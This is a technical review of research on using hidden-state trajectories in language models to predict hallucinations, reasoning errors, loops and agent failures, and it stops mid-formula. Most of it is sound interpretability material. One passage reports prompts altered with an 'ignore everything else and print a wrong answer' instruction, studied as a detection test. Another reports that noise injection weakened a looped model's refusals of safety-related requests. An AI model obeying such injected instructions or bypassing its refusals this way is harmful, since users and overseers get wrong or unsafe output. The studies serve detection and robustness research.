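# Hidden-State Trajectories as Runtime Signals of Language Model Failure

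## What a hidden-state trajectory is and which failures it is meant to predict

A hidden-state trajectory is the sequence of internal vectors that a language model computes while it reads or writes a text. Whoever runs the model can record these vectors as they arise. Much research from 2025 and 2026 examines whether the shape of the sequence warns of a failure: a false answer, a faulty chain of reasoning, endlessly repeating text, or an agent that will not finish its task. Such a warning would be useful because a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one, and checking it afterwards requires a person, a reference answer or a second model.

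### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) compares six open models with vocabularies of about 128,000 to 201,000 tokens. For each token, the model stores a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding, which a stack of layers then modifies. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model used in many of these studies, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Within a layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats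 the process.

Layers add to the vector they receive. If h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and f is the computation of the next layer, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)).

Each layer adds an update to its input instead of replacing it, which is why researchers call the running vector the residual stream, a name that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) credits to Elhage and colleagues (2021). The final hidden state therefore equals the embedding plus the sum of all the updates (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). For example, in two dimensions, an embedding of (1, 0) followed by the updates (0, 1) and (2, 0) gives a path through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). Real models add updates the same way, but in thousands of dimensions.

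The equation has the form of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically: compute the direction of motion at the current point, take a step, and repeat. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) builds on this equivalence, which makes it natural to use the vocabulary of dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a state and a rule for how that state changes, and physicists have long described such systems with tools such as velocity, curvature and stability.

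A transformer fits the description of a dynamical system only loosely. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) point out in *Chaos in reason* that every layer has its own weights, so the rule for updating the state changes at each step. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treat the residual stream as a dynamical system but grant that transformers lack the built-in evolution over time that recurrent networks have. The sequence of states also stops after a fixed number of layers, so there is no long run in which the state could approach anything.

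### Three paths under one name

The literature uses "trajectory" for at least three different sequences.

| Path | Where the points come from | Number of points | What produces the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer path | one token, after every layer | fixed by the architecture | another layer, with its own weights |
| Token path | one layer, at successive tokens or sentences | grows with the answer | the same model, plus the token just chosen |
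| Run path | one layer, at successive steps of an agent's task | grows with the task | the same model, plus whatever the tools and the environment return |

Jaca and colleagues distinguish the first two as "vertical" and "horizontal" trajectories. For the third, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, condense all the tokens of each agent action into a single vector and follow how that vector changes from action to action. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) does something similar across the turns of a conversation. Other work does not separate the layer path from the token path. Damirchi and colleagues join the layer paths of successive tokens into one long sequence, and Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, describe the two paths as equivalent views.

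Layer, token and run paths are not equivalent for predicting failure. Once the forward pass has begun, a layer path receives outside input only through attention to earlier tokens. Each step of a token path brings in a new word, so neighbouring states differ partly because the words differ. The token path has one advantage as a dynamical system, since the same function applies at every step. But what comes next depends on the whole context window, of which the plotted vector is a small part, and random sampling usually adds noise. A run path is also affected by outside events, so a web page that fails to load will shift the hidden state even if the agent has made no mistake. A small step can therefore mean different things on different paths. Between late layers it may mark the ordinary end of a computation, while a long series of near-identical states along the tokens may mean that the model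 is repeating itself. A result on one path has to be tested separately on the others.

### Settling, oscillation, collapse and looping

Four shapes recur in this research. Each corresponds to something that one can compute, though usually in more than one way.

*Settling* means that a path, or the prediction read from it, largely stops changing before the end. Researchers read a prediction from an intermediate layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to that layer's hidden state to get a provisional next-token distribution. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each layer's provisional distribution is from the final one and defines the settling depth as the first layer at which that distance falls to a threshold. A prediction that reaches the threshold therefore counts as settled at that layer even if it later moves away from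 the final distribution.

The measured settling depth depends heavily on the choice of measure. In one model examined in *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026), a measure based on angles in the residual stream puts settling at about 0.4 of the model's depth, while the logit lens puts it above 0.9. Chen and colleagues found that answers with a larger share of late-settling tokens tended to be more accurate in 30 of 32 model-benchmark pairs, so early settling is not a sign that a model is working well.

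*Oscillation* means that the path or the prediction repeatedly reverses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) counts reversals in models that answer yes-or-no questions about images, and reports more flips between consecutive layers when the image is noisier. A geometric measure is the cosine of the angle between one step and the next, which is +1 when the path continues straight ahead and −1 when it turns straight back. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, found a cosine of about −0.4 along the token path in law, science, code and mathematics, in models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and interpreted it as a universal oscillation in reasoning.

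That reading should be judged against the correlation expected from pure noise, which is −0.5. If the points of a path are independent random draws with variance σ², consecutive steps share a point that enters one step with a plus sign and the other with a minus. The steps therefore have covariance −σ² and variance 2σ² each, which gives a correlation of −1/2. *Local Temporal Contrasts on Human Motion Data Induce a Latent Geometry* (2026) derives this value in a study of human movement. Anderson's −0.4 is close to it, so it may show only that successive final-layer states are weakly related. Anderson also attributes the figure to attention and feed-forward layers pulling in opposite directions, but a measurement across tokens cannot establish what happens between layers.

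*Collapse* means that the path becomes confined to a small or low-dimensional region. A common measure is the number of independent directions (principal components) needed to capture 95 percent of the variation among the points. In Anderson's data, that number for legal reasoning was 501 in the smaller model and 274 in the larger one, so this collapse came with scale rather than failure. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different collapse, which occurs in repeating text. The hidden states of the same token become almost identical from one repetition to the next, with a cosine near 1, and the entropy of the next-token distribution (how spread out it is) drops towards zero. A monitor that checked only for low dimension would treat the two cases alike.

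*Looping* means that the path keeps returning to places it has already visited. Duan and colleagues average the final-layer states over each sentence, sort the averages into 200 clusters and track the order in which the text visits them. In the loops they show, the path starts cycling through the same few clusters while the sentences still differ in wording. The term is unrelated to looped models, which are built to apply the same layers several times.

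### Attractors, mostly by analogy

Papers in this field often call the place where a trajectory ends up an attractor. In mathematics, a set is an attractor only if nearby states move towards it as the same rule is applied repeatedly, and then stay there. Looped models can roughly meet this standard because they apply the same layers repeatedly. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports that, in one such model, both the state and the output changed less with every pass. The divergence between successive outputs fell from 0.39 at the second pass to 0.0000085 at the sixteenth.

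The evidence for attractors is thinner in ordinary transformers. Fernando and Guitchounts moved the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to artificial positions at several depths and tracked its path. After a displacement in the middle layers, the path tended to return towards its usual course, but after one at the very start or near the end, it often finished far away. They called this a "pseudo-attractor", which seems about right. Cherukuri and Varshney go further and prove that a path can become trapped near a reference state, but their proof assumes that each layer in a block pulls states towards that reference. They note that contraction everywhere would destroy information the model needs. Duan and colleagues use "semantic attractor" as a figure of speech for the circling they observed when a model repeats itself. One can measure whether a path stays in one region, but showing that the region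 pulled it in requires a separate test.

### The failures

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the given source. Hallucinations are easier to label on some tasks than on others. A factual question may have a single right answer, while a summary has many acceptable versions. Cherukuri and Varshney found that hidden states separated true from hallucinated output more clearly on the first kind of task than on the second.

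A wrong reasoning trace is a worked solution that ends in an incorrect answer. Labeling it only as "wrong" doesn't record how it failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of wrong trace by restarting the model several times from each of several intermediate points and counting how often it still reaches the right answer. If it almost never does, even when given only the problem, the problem is too hard for the model, and they call the trace a capability gap. If the model can still reach the right answer from every point they test, the trace is a near miss, and another attempt may well succeed. In the remaining traces, the model has a chance of success until some step and then loses it. Capability gaps were the most common type in both models they studied, versions of the open model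 Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

In a repetition loop, the model gets stuck repeating the same tokens or statements. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some sequence of 30 units of text occurs at least 20 times. In one of its examples, a small reasoning model correctly counts the ways to pair up twelve letters, then repeatedly derives the same minor fact, and finally repeats a single statement endlessly. The text alone is enough to detect this last stage, so hidden states are of interest mainly for the stage before it.

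An agent is a system in which a model pursues a task over many steps, calling tools and reacting to what they return. It can fail in ways that a single answer cannot, such as drifting away from what the user asked or staying on the task but never completing it. The environment or a person judges the outcome of the run as a whole, which does not show which step caused a failure. Yeh and colleagues count a step as contributing to failure if it is wrong given what came before it, no later step corrects it, and it plays a part in the failure. Several steps in one run can meet these criteria.

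### Probes and AUROC

The usual tool for reading any of this from a hidden state is a probe, a small classifier trained on recorded states with known outcomes. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) fits such a probe to an agent's hidden state at each step to predict success or failure. Training favors any feature that predicts the label, so a probe may pick up the wording, format or topic of the examples, as *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) warns. The probe may then fail when these change.

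Researchers mostly grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random failure above a random success. Suppose a probe gives three failed answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. These make nine pairs of a failure and a success. The failures at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three successes, and the failure at 0.4 outscores two of them. The probe therefore ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector that scored every failure above every success would get 1.

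A working monitor also needs a threshold. An alarm at 0.5 would catch two of the three failures but also go off for the correct answer at 0.6, a false positive rate of one third. AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how rare failures are, although the rarity of failures largely determines how many of the alarms in deployment are false.

An AUROC should also be compared with a simple baseline. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe that distinguished correct from incorrect traces with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77, so most of the probe's performance could be achieved without hidden states. With agents, a detector may also score well just by recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore also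 calculates AUROC within tasks, where difficulty is the same for failed and successful runs.

### Detecting, predicting and locating a failure

Early prediction uses only the beginning of an answer or run to forecast whether it will fail, whereas detection after the fact uses the finished answer or run. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained probes to forecast whether an agent would fail. For a small Qwen3 model on a web-shopping task, the AUROC was 0.591 after the first round and 0.896 after the third, measured on the runs still going at each point. Unlike detection at the end, such a forecast could save compute by allowing a run that is likely to fail to be stopped early.

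Localization means finding the step at which the failure began. Good detection does not guarantee good localization. In the study where Subhnil and colleagues reached 0.81 for detection, no single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the trace. Knowing where the failure began also helps in training a detector. If every step of a failed run is labeled "failure", a probe learns to flag early steps at which nothing had yet gone wrong. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) deals with this by finding the earliest serious error that the agent never corrected and treating the steps before it as sound.

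## How a prediction settles or changes from layer to layer

The easiest way to follow a layer path is to turn each hidden state on it into a next-token prediction. This shows at which layer the eventual answer becomes the top prediction, and whether another token ever displaces it. Several recent methods treat a late change of prediction as a sign that the model is about to write something false. It is not obvious that a late change signals an error, because the late layers would have no use if they never changed the prediction.

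### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens dates from 2020, when a researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied the last step of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to hidden states from the middle of the network. In that last step, the model normalizes the hidden state (rescales it to a standard size), multiplies it by the output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. At layer l, the lens gives

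p(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l))),

where W is the output matrix. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive this formula by setting the updates of all later layers to zero. So p(l) is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2 it moved fairly steadily towards the final prediction.

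The lens worked less well on other models. In BLOOM and a small version of OPT, two open models from 2022, it often returned the token that the model had just read in more than half of the layers. One reason is that the lens leaves out the later layers' updates, which do not average out to zero, so every reading shifts in the same direction. Another is that the encoding changes from layer to layer, so the output matrix, which fits the last layer, decodes earlier ones incorrectly. Belrose and colleagues measured the resulting bias by comparing the average probability that the lens and the final layer gave each token. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two related models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. An apparent change of prediction in the early layers may therefore be only a change of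 encoding.

The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned translation at each layer:

p(l) = softmax(W · norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l))).

The matrix A(l) undoes the drift, and the vector b(l) undoes the constant shift. Training adjusts both until the reading matches the model's own final distribution as closely as possible. Since the target is the model's output rather than the right answer, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. The lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and the directions that most affected its reading also tended to have the most effect on the model's output. However, the translation may learn to predict the last layer's output and so show a prediction before the model has finished computing it.

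Belrose and colleagues also used the whole sequence of readings to detect altered prompts. They altered multiple-choice prompts by adding an instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer, then looked for unusual sequences with a detector trained only on normal prompts. The detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 on five of nine tasks. A baseline that used the hidden state of a single middle layer also reached 1.00 on those five, and it did better than the detector on two of the other tasks and worse on one.

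### Settling depth

The settling depth of a token is the first layer from which the top prediction stays the same through the final layer. The table below uses made-up values to show settling depth for two prompts in a six-layer model. For simplicity, the second prompt has only three possible continuations.

| Layer | "The capital of France is": top token | "The capital of Australia is": Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Top token |
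|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lyon (0.38) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Sydney |
| 2 | Paris (0.45) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Sydney |
| 3 | Paris (0.60) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Sydney |
| 4 | Paris (0.75) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Canberra |
| 5 | Paris (0.88) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | Sydney |
| 6 | Paris (0.95) | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | Canberra |

The French prompt has a settling depth of 2, although the probability of "Paris" keeps rising afterwards. The prediction for the Australian prompt switches three times and settles on the correct answer only at layer 6.

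The threshold measure of Chen and colleagues can give a very different result from settling depth because it compares whole distributions, not just the leading token. They set a threshold of 0.5 on the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final distribution. In the Australian example, the first and last rows are only 0.16 bits apart, so the token has settled at layer 1 by this measure. Distances can be much larger with real vocabularies, but this difference between the measures remains.

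Predictions often settle late, especially for words that carry information. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared the prediction at each layer of the 32-layer LLaMA-7B with the one at the last layer while the model answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The prediction was still changing in the last few layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but hardly changed after the middle layers for "was", "the" and phrases copied from the question. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in an answer from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, where tokens after "+" or "=" settled late. The answer "13" also settled late at first, but appeared in earlier layers once the model had written it.

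In agent tasks, predictions can routinely settle late. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* reports that in the model Minimax-M2, the overlap with the final predictions stabilized only at the last layer in all three domains it examined. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that Chen and colleagues' measure of late settling flags a large fraction of tokens, which makes it a weak signal on its own.

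### Acting on late changes

Chuang and colleagues proposed DoLa, one of the first methods to use these changes against hallucination. At each token it finds the earlier layer M whose prediction is furthest from that of the final layer N, and scores each candidate token x by

log p(N)(x) − log p(M)(x).

DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability. Among these, it favors tokens whose probability rose between an earlier layer and the final one, on the assumption that late layers add facts to a merely plausible guess. In one illustration about the capital of Washington State, the probability of "Seattle" stays about the same across layers, while that of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in later layers. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score from 40.6 to 63.8 on one version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's score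 on school mathematics barely changed, going from 10.8 to 10.5.

Those gains have not carried over well to newer models. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, found that DoLa did worse than ordinary decoding on all nine scores they measured for Llama 3 8B. Their own method starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that some late layers introduce the errors. To find those layers, they take the change that each layer makes to the predicted distribution,

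Δ(l) = p(l) − p(l−1),

and compute the cosine between successive changes:

c(l) = Δ(l) · Δ(l−1) / (‖Δ(l)‖ ‖Δ(l−1)‖).

A layer-reversal score c(l) near −1 means the layer undoes the previous layer's change. The score measures turns in the prediction, whereas curvature measures turns in the hidden-state path. In the Australian example, layer 4 changes the three probabilities by (−0.15, +0.20, −0.05) and layer 5 changes them by (+0.13, −0.08, −0.05), which gives c(5) = −0.81. Layer 6 has almost the same score, −0.83, even though layer 5 moved the prediction to the wrong city and layer 6 moved it back to the right one.

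Li and colleagues nevertheless found a connection between the score and accuracy. When they skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3 8B, the layers whose removal helped tended to have negative scores, though the last layer was an exception. Their method therefore checks the second half of the network and, wherever c(l) falls below −0.15, blends the layer's hidden state with the one before it. The formula is meant to give a layer less weight when its reversal is stronger. At the setting that worked best, however, this weight is always between 0.497 and 0.5, so the method in effect averages the two states equally.

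The table gives some of the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the model's activations using a trained classifier. UAD adjusts the output using uncertainty, and Activation Decoding does so using activations.

| Decoding method | TruthfulQA (single best answer) | MMLU (exam questions) | TriviaQA | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.72 | 65.25 | 71.61 | 54.89 |
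| DoLa | 38.43 | 61.36 | 70.77 | 54.74 |
| ITI | 37.14 | 64.28 | 67.37 | 54.36 |
| UAD | 39.59 | 65.43 | 64.09 | 55.02 |
| Activation Decoding | 35.45 | 60.69 | 70.48 | 53.39 |
| Layer skipping | 41.74 | 65.43 | 72.65 | 55.42 |

Layer skipping beat ordinary decoding by 0.2 to 2 points on all nine scores. It also usually came first on the older Llama 2 7B, but DoLa beat it on one TruthfulQA score and ordinary decoding beat it slightly on MMLU. The gains also depend on the settings. With a threshold of −0.05 instead of −0.15, the second TruthfulQA score for Llama 3 8B fell just below that of ordinary decoding. Extending the method down to layer 4 cut the GSM8K score to 37.24, so reversals in early layers either reflect bad readings or belong to computation the model needs.

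These experiments do not show that a reversal predicts a false answer. Li and colleagues gave no AUROC for the score and did not try averaging randomly chosen layers, which might also help a little.

A second method applies the idea to models that answer questions about images. Liu (2026), in *HTDC*, compares each layer's change in prediction with a running average of the recent changes, restricted to the leading tokens and the possible answers. If Δ(l) is the current change and m(l) the running average, the hesitation at layer l is

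r(l) = 1 − cos(Δ(l), m(l)).

Each layer's score is 0 when the layer continues the recent trend and 2 when it goes directly against it. A token's overall score combines the average of these scores over late layers with the share of layers that show a spike. If the overall score is high enough, the method runs the model twice more, once with a degraded image and once with the question emptied of its content. It then lowers the score of answers that remain likely without the evidence that should support them.

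On LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model, Liu's method reduced the share of image captions that mentioned an absent object from 18.2 to 11.6 percent. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 61.9 to 58.2 percent. Visual contrastive decoding, which compares the original image with a distorted one at every token, reduced the share of captions with absent objects to 12.2 percent, but its captions mentioned only 26.5 percent of the real objects. On the newer Qwen3-VL, Liu's method reduced the share of captions with absent objects from 21.6 to 4.4 percent. DAMO, which smooths hidden states across layers, reduced it to 3.4 percent with almost the same coverage of real objects.

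The hesitation score's clearest benefit is shorter running time. It triggered the extra runs at 5.3 percent of steps in one benchmark and added 17 percent to the running time, compared with 178 percent for visual contrastive decoding. But applying the correction at every token reduced hallucinations further, while lowering coverage by about two points. The reduction on LLaVA-v1.5 came entirely from the run with the emptied question, since the captions were as bad without that run as under ordinary decoding. Liu did not test whether hesitation separates hallucinated tokens from correct ones, or whether triggering the correction at random steps would have worked as well.

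### Looped models, where settling is part of the computation

In an ordinary transformer, a lens reads a prediction from a middle layer that was never trained to produce one. Looped models largely avoid this problem because every pass through the shared layers ends at the same point in the network, so the usual output layer can read the result. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) examined eight such models with 1.3 to 3.5 billion parameters.

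Each model follows one of two designs. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once and each pass receives only the state from the previous pass, so h(t+1) = f(h(t)). A re-read loop starts from a random state and receives the encoded prompt e at every pass, so h(t+1) = f(h(t), e). Olszowiec and colleagues counted a token's state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first. The table shows their results on competition mathematics problems.

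| Model | Loop | Passes | Tokens whose state settles | Answer tokens already final after pass 1 | Changes of top token, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 6 | 10% | 82% | 0.40 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | carry | 6 | 40% | 83% | 0.36 |
| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 6 | 94% | 89% | 0.26 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | carry | 6 | 92% | 90% | 0.24 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 20 | 100% | 34% | 0.72 |
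| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8 | 100% | 90% | 0.35 |
| Huginn-3.5B | re-read | 16 | 98% | 42% | 1.35 |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 16 | 100% | 88% | 0.29 |

A settled state is different from a settled prediction. In Ouro-1.4B, the state usually keeps moving to the end, but four out of five answer tokens are final after one pass. Huginn's state almost always settles, but its top token changes more often along the way than any other model's. Difficulty had little effect on either. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels in every model. The exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

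Extra passes can also undo a correct prediction. Olszowiec and colleagues tested this on the words of the prompt, where the true next token is known. Ouro-1.4B was trained with four passes, and its accuracy fell from 60.5 to 58.0 percent when it ran for six. In its reasoning version, the loop turned 9.1 percent of predictions from right to wrong and 7.0 percent from wrong to right. Huginn's accuracy instead rose with more passes, from 45.4 to 62.0 percent, and then levelled off.

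Injecting noise tests whether a settled state attracts nearby states. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the state from which the loop starts. Noise four times the size of that state made every carry model write broken or unrelated text. Re-read models kept their usual rates of broken text and refusals even when the noise was fifty times the size of the state. With noise twice the size of the state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently but refused only 25 percent of safety-related requests, down from 73 percent. Of the 73 responses that changed, most misread the request or never reached an answer, and 12 complied with the request.

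The difference depends more on where the prompt is stored than on whether the state settles. Noise in a carry loop damages the only copy of the prompt, while a re-read loop gets a clean copy at each pass and is also trained from random starting states. LoopUS settled on every token and still broke down, so settling does not show that a state can recover from a disturbance.

Researchers also disagree on whether looped language models should settle at all. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) argues for training them to reach a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged, while others prefer a small, fixed number of passes. If a model reaches the same fixed point for a given input from any starting state, its trajectory can show how quickly it settled, but not a different answer.

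### What the orbits do

Some looped models circle or alternate around a state instead of moving straight towards it. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) studies these orbits in two small networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and don't generate text. In the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which has 7 million parameters, the slowest part of the motion jumps from one side of the solution to the other, turning almost exactly 180 degrees per step. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters, it spirals inwards, turning about 4 degrees per step.

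Close to a solution, one can treat the loop as approximately linear. Let u be the displacement along the alternating direction and e the rest of the displacement. Then

u(t+1) = −r u(t) and e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t),

where r is at most 1, A describes how the rest would evolve by itself, and B how strongly the alternation disturbs it. If e would die out faster than u by itself, the coupling forces it to shrink at the slower rate r. The time to come within a small distance d of the solution is then roughly log(1/d) / (−log r). For d = 0.001, that is about 66 steps if r is 0.90 and 342 if r is 0.98.

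Park and Rusch checked this in the real, nonlinear networks. They removed the alternating part once, near the solution, and let the network continue unchanged. It settled sooner, by about the predicted amount. The median settling time fell from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. At this stage the oscillation decays slowly, which delays settling but doesn't change the answer.

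The alternating motion seems to be useful earlier in the run. When Park and Rusch halved it in FPRM before the answer had stabilized, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 13.1. Removing a similar amount of early motion from a direction that did not alternate lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which was not clearly different from zero. Halving the alternation after the answer had stabilized did not lower accuracy. The intervals for the two early interventions overlap, so the evidence that alternation matters more than other early motion is only suggestive.

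The orbits analyzed in these experiments surround solutions that decode to the correct answer, so oscillation occurs in successful runs, and the experiments don't show that it indicates failure. It remains open whether oscillation is stronger in failed runs. Settling doesn't guarantee a correct answer. FPRM stops when its state becomes nearly stationary, and 8.9 percent of its stops on hard Sudoku puzzles came with a wrong solution.

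Park and Rusch reduced that figure by changing what counts as settled. Their model, QRR, gives each token's state an angle that doesn't affect the answer, and its stopping rule ignores changes in that angle. QRR stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. Only 0.1 percent of its stops were wrong, but it failed to stop within the limit on 2 percent of puzzles. On mazes with a single solution, the two models were about equally accurate when they stopped. Both took longer on harder Sudoku puzzles, whereas most of the looped language models did not take longer on harder mathematics.

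*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) offers some evidence that failure to settle can matter. It links reliable performance over many passes to whether training produced a network that settles, which on mazes depended on the random seed. This evidence comes from tiny models and synthetic puzzles. The paper also places Huginn in a "marginal" family, although Olszowiec and colleagues count 98 percent of that model's tokens as settled, so whether a model counts as settling depends on the test used.

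### When late settling means error

When an ordinary language model settles late on its prediction for a single token, the best-supported explanation is that the prediction was difficult. Belrose and colleagues compared settling depth in Pythia 12B, an open model with saved training checkpoints, with the point in training at which the model's answer to each question stopped changing. On all eleven tasks, questions that took longer to learn also tended to settle in later layers, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. They measured settling depth with the tuned lens. With the logit lens, the correlation for recognizing duplicate questions was −0.34 instead of 0.59. The choice of lens can therefore reverse a result about settling, and Chen, Li and Liu all used the logit lens, which is the simpler of the two.

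A difficult prediction is not necessarily wrong, particularly in long reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that later settling was associated with higher accuracy, with an average correlation across five groups of answers of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best measure of output confidence and 0.59 for a preference for shorter answers. The advantage is modest, and shorter length did better in 12 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. A correlation across five group averages also gives little indication of how well the measure would flag a single wrong answer.

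A late switch can also result from ambiguity. If a sentence could continue equally well with "big" or "large", a tiny change in a late layer can swap the top token, and neither word is a mistake. The final probabilities show this near tie, so a monitor can detect it without reading hidden states.

Late settling does mean error when the late layers replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. Belrose and colleagues caused this in three models by showing them examples with incorrect labels before the real question. Accuracy peaked at an earlier layer and fell to chance at the last. Something similar happens in the reasoning versions of Ouro when later passes make more predictions wrong than they correct. In both cases the researchers could identify the harmful switch because they knew the right answer. Without that answer, a switch from right to wrong looks like the correction in the Australian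 example. A majority vote over the passes does not solve the problem either. In the looped models, 3 to 11 percent of prompt tokens had the correct prediction at some pass but not at the last, yet the vote never beat the best single pass.

A late switch would be more informative if a monitor compared it with what is usual for the same kind of token, such as comparing a year with other years. The monitor would also need to hold output confidence fixed, because hard and ambiguous tokens tend to have low confidence anyway. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu made that comparison, so their gains show that changing the computation at some late switches can help, but not that late switches identify false statements.

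## Measuring the path of the hidden state through the layers

A lens shows only what a hidden state implies about the next token. Other methods skip the translation into tokens and measure how the hidden state itself moves from layer to layer. They avoid the bias of the logit lens, but movement in thousands of dimensions has no obvious meaning, so researchers have to find out by experiment which movements accompany wrong answers.

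### Step size, turning angle and arc length

The basic quantity is the step from one layer to the next,

d(l) = h(l+1) − h(l),

which is the update that the layer adds to the residual stream. Damirchi and colleagues describe the path in terms borrowed from mechanics, with the layer number in the role of time:

- The step size, or velocity, is v(l) = ‖d(l)‖.
- The change of step size, or acceleration, is a(l) = v(l) − v(l−1).
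- The turning angle is the angle between consecutive steps. Its cosine is d(l) · d(l−1) / (‖d(l)‖ ‖d(l−1)‖).
- The arc length is the sum of all the step sizes.

Two short paths in the plane show how these measures differ. The straight path runs through (0, 1), (1, 1), (3, 1) and (6, 1). The reversing path runs through (0, 1), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (2, 1).

| Measure | Straight path | Reversing path |
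|---|---|---|
| Step sizes | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Changes of step size | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
| Turning angles | 0°, 0° | 180°, 180° |
| Cosines of the turning angles | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Arc length | 6 | 6 |
| Distance from start to end | 6 | 2 |

A path that progresses steadily and one that moves back and forth can have the same step sizes, changes in step size and arc length. The turning angle distinguishes them, as does comparing the arc length with the distance from start to end.

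The names of these measures can be misleading. Damirchi and colleagues call the cosine "directional curvature" and write that higher values mean more abrupt turns, but with their formula, lower values mean sharper turns, as the table shows. They also define "kinematic curvature" as the length of the change between two steps divided by the squared length of the later step. A straight line has no curvature, but this measure gives 0.25 and 0.11 for the straight path because it also responds to steps getting longer.

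A turning angle also needs a reference value. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine that is rarely more than 0.03 from zero. Unrelated updates would produce turns of about 90 degrees, so a turn of that size does not by itself mean that the model changed course. For pure noise along the token path, the reference cosine is −0.5, because that case assumes independent points rather than independent steps.

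### Chain-of-Embedding, a score without training labels

In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to build a failure score from such measures. At each layer, they average the hidden states of all the tokens in the answer, which gives one path through the layers per answer. For each step, they compute the magnitude M(l), which is the step size, and the angle A(l) between the vectors h(l) and h(l+1), both drawn from the origin.

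This angle differs from the turning angle. On the straight path above, it is 45, 27 and 9 degrees, although the path never turns. It also depends on the path's distance from the origin, because a step of a given length covers a larger angle when it is closer to the origin. Wang and colleagues found that the middle states of incorrect answers lay closer to the origin, and they attribute the larger angles of those answers to this.

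Some answers start and end far apart, which makes their paths longer whatever happens in between. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues divide every step by the distance between the first and last states, and every angle by the angle between those states. Averaged over the L steps, the features are

Mag = (1/L) Σ M(l) / M(0, L),

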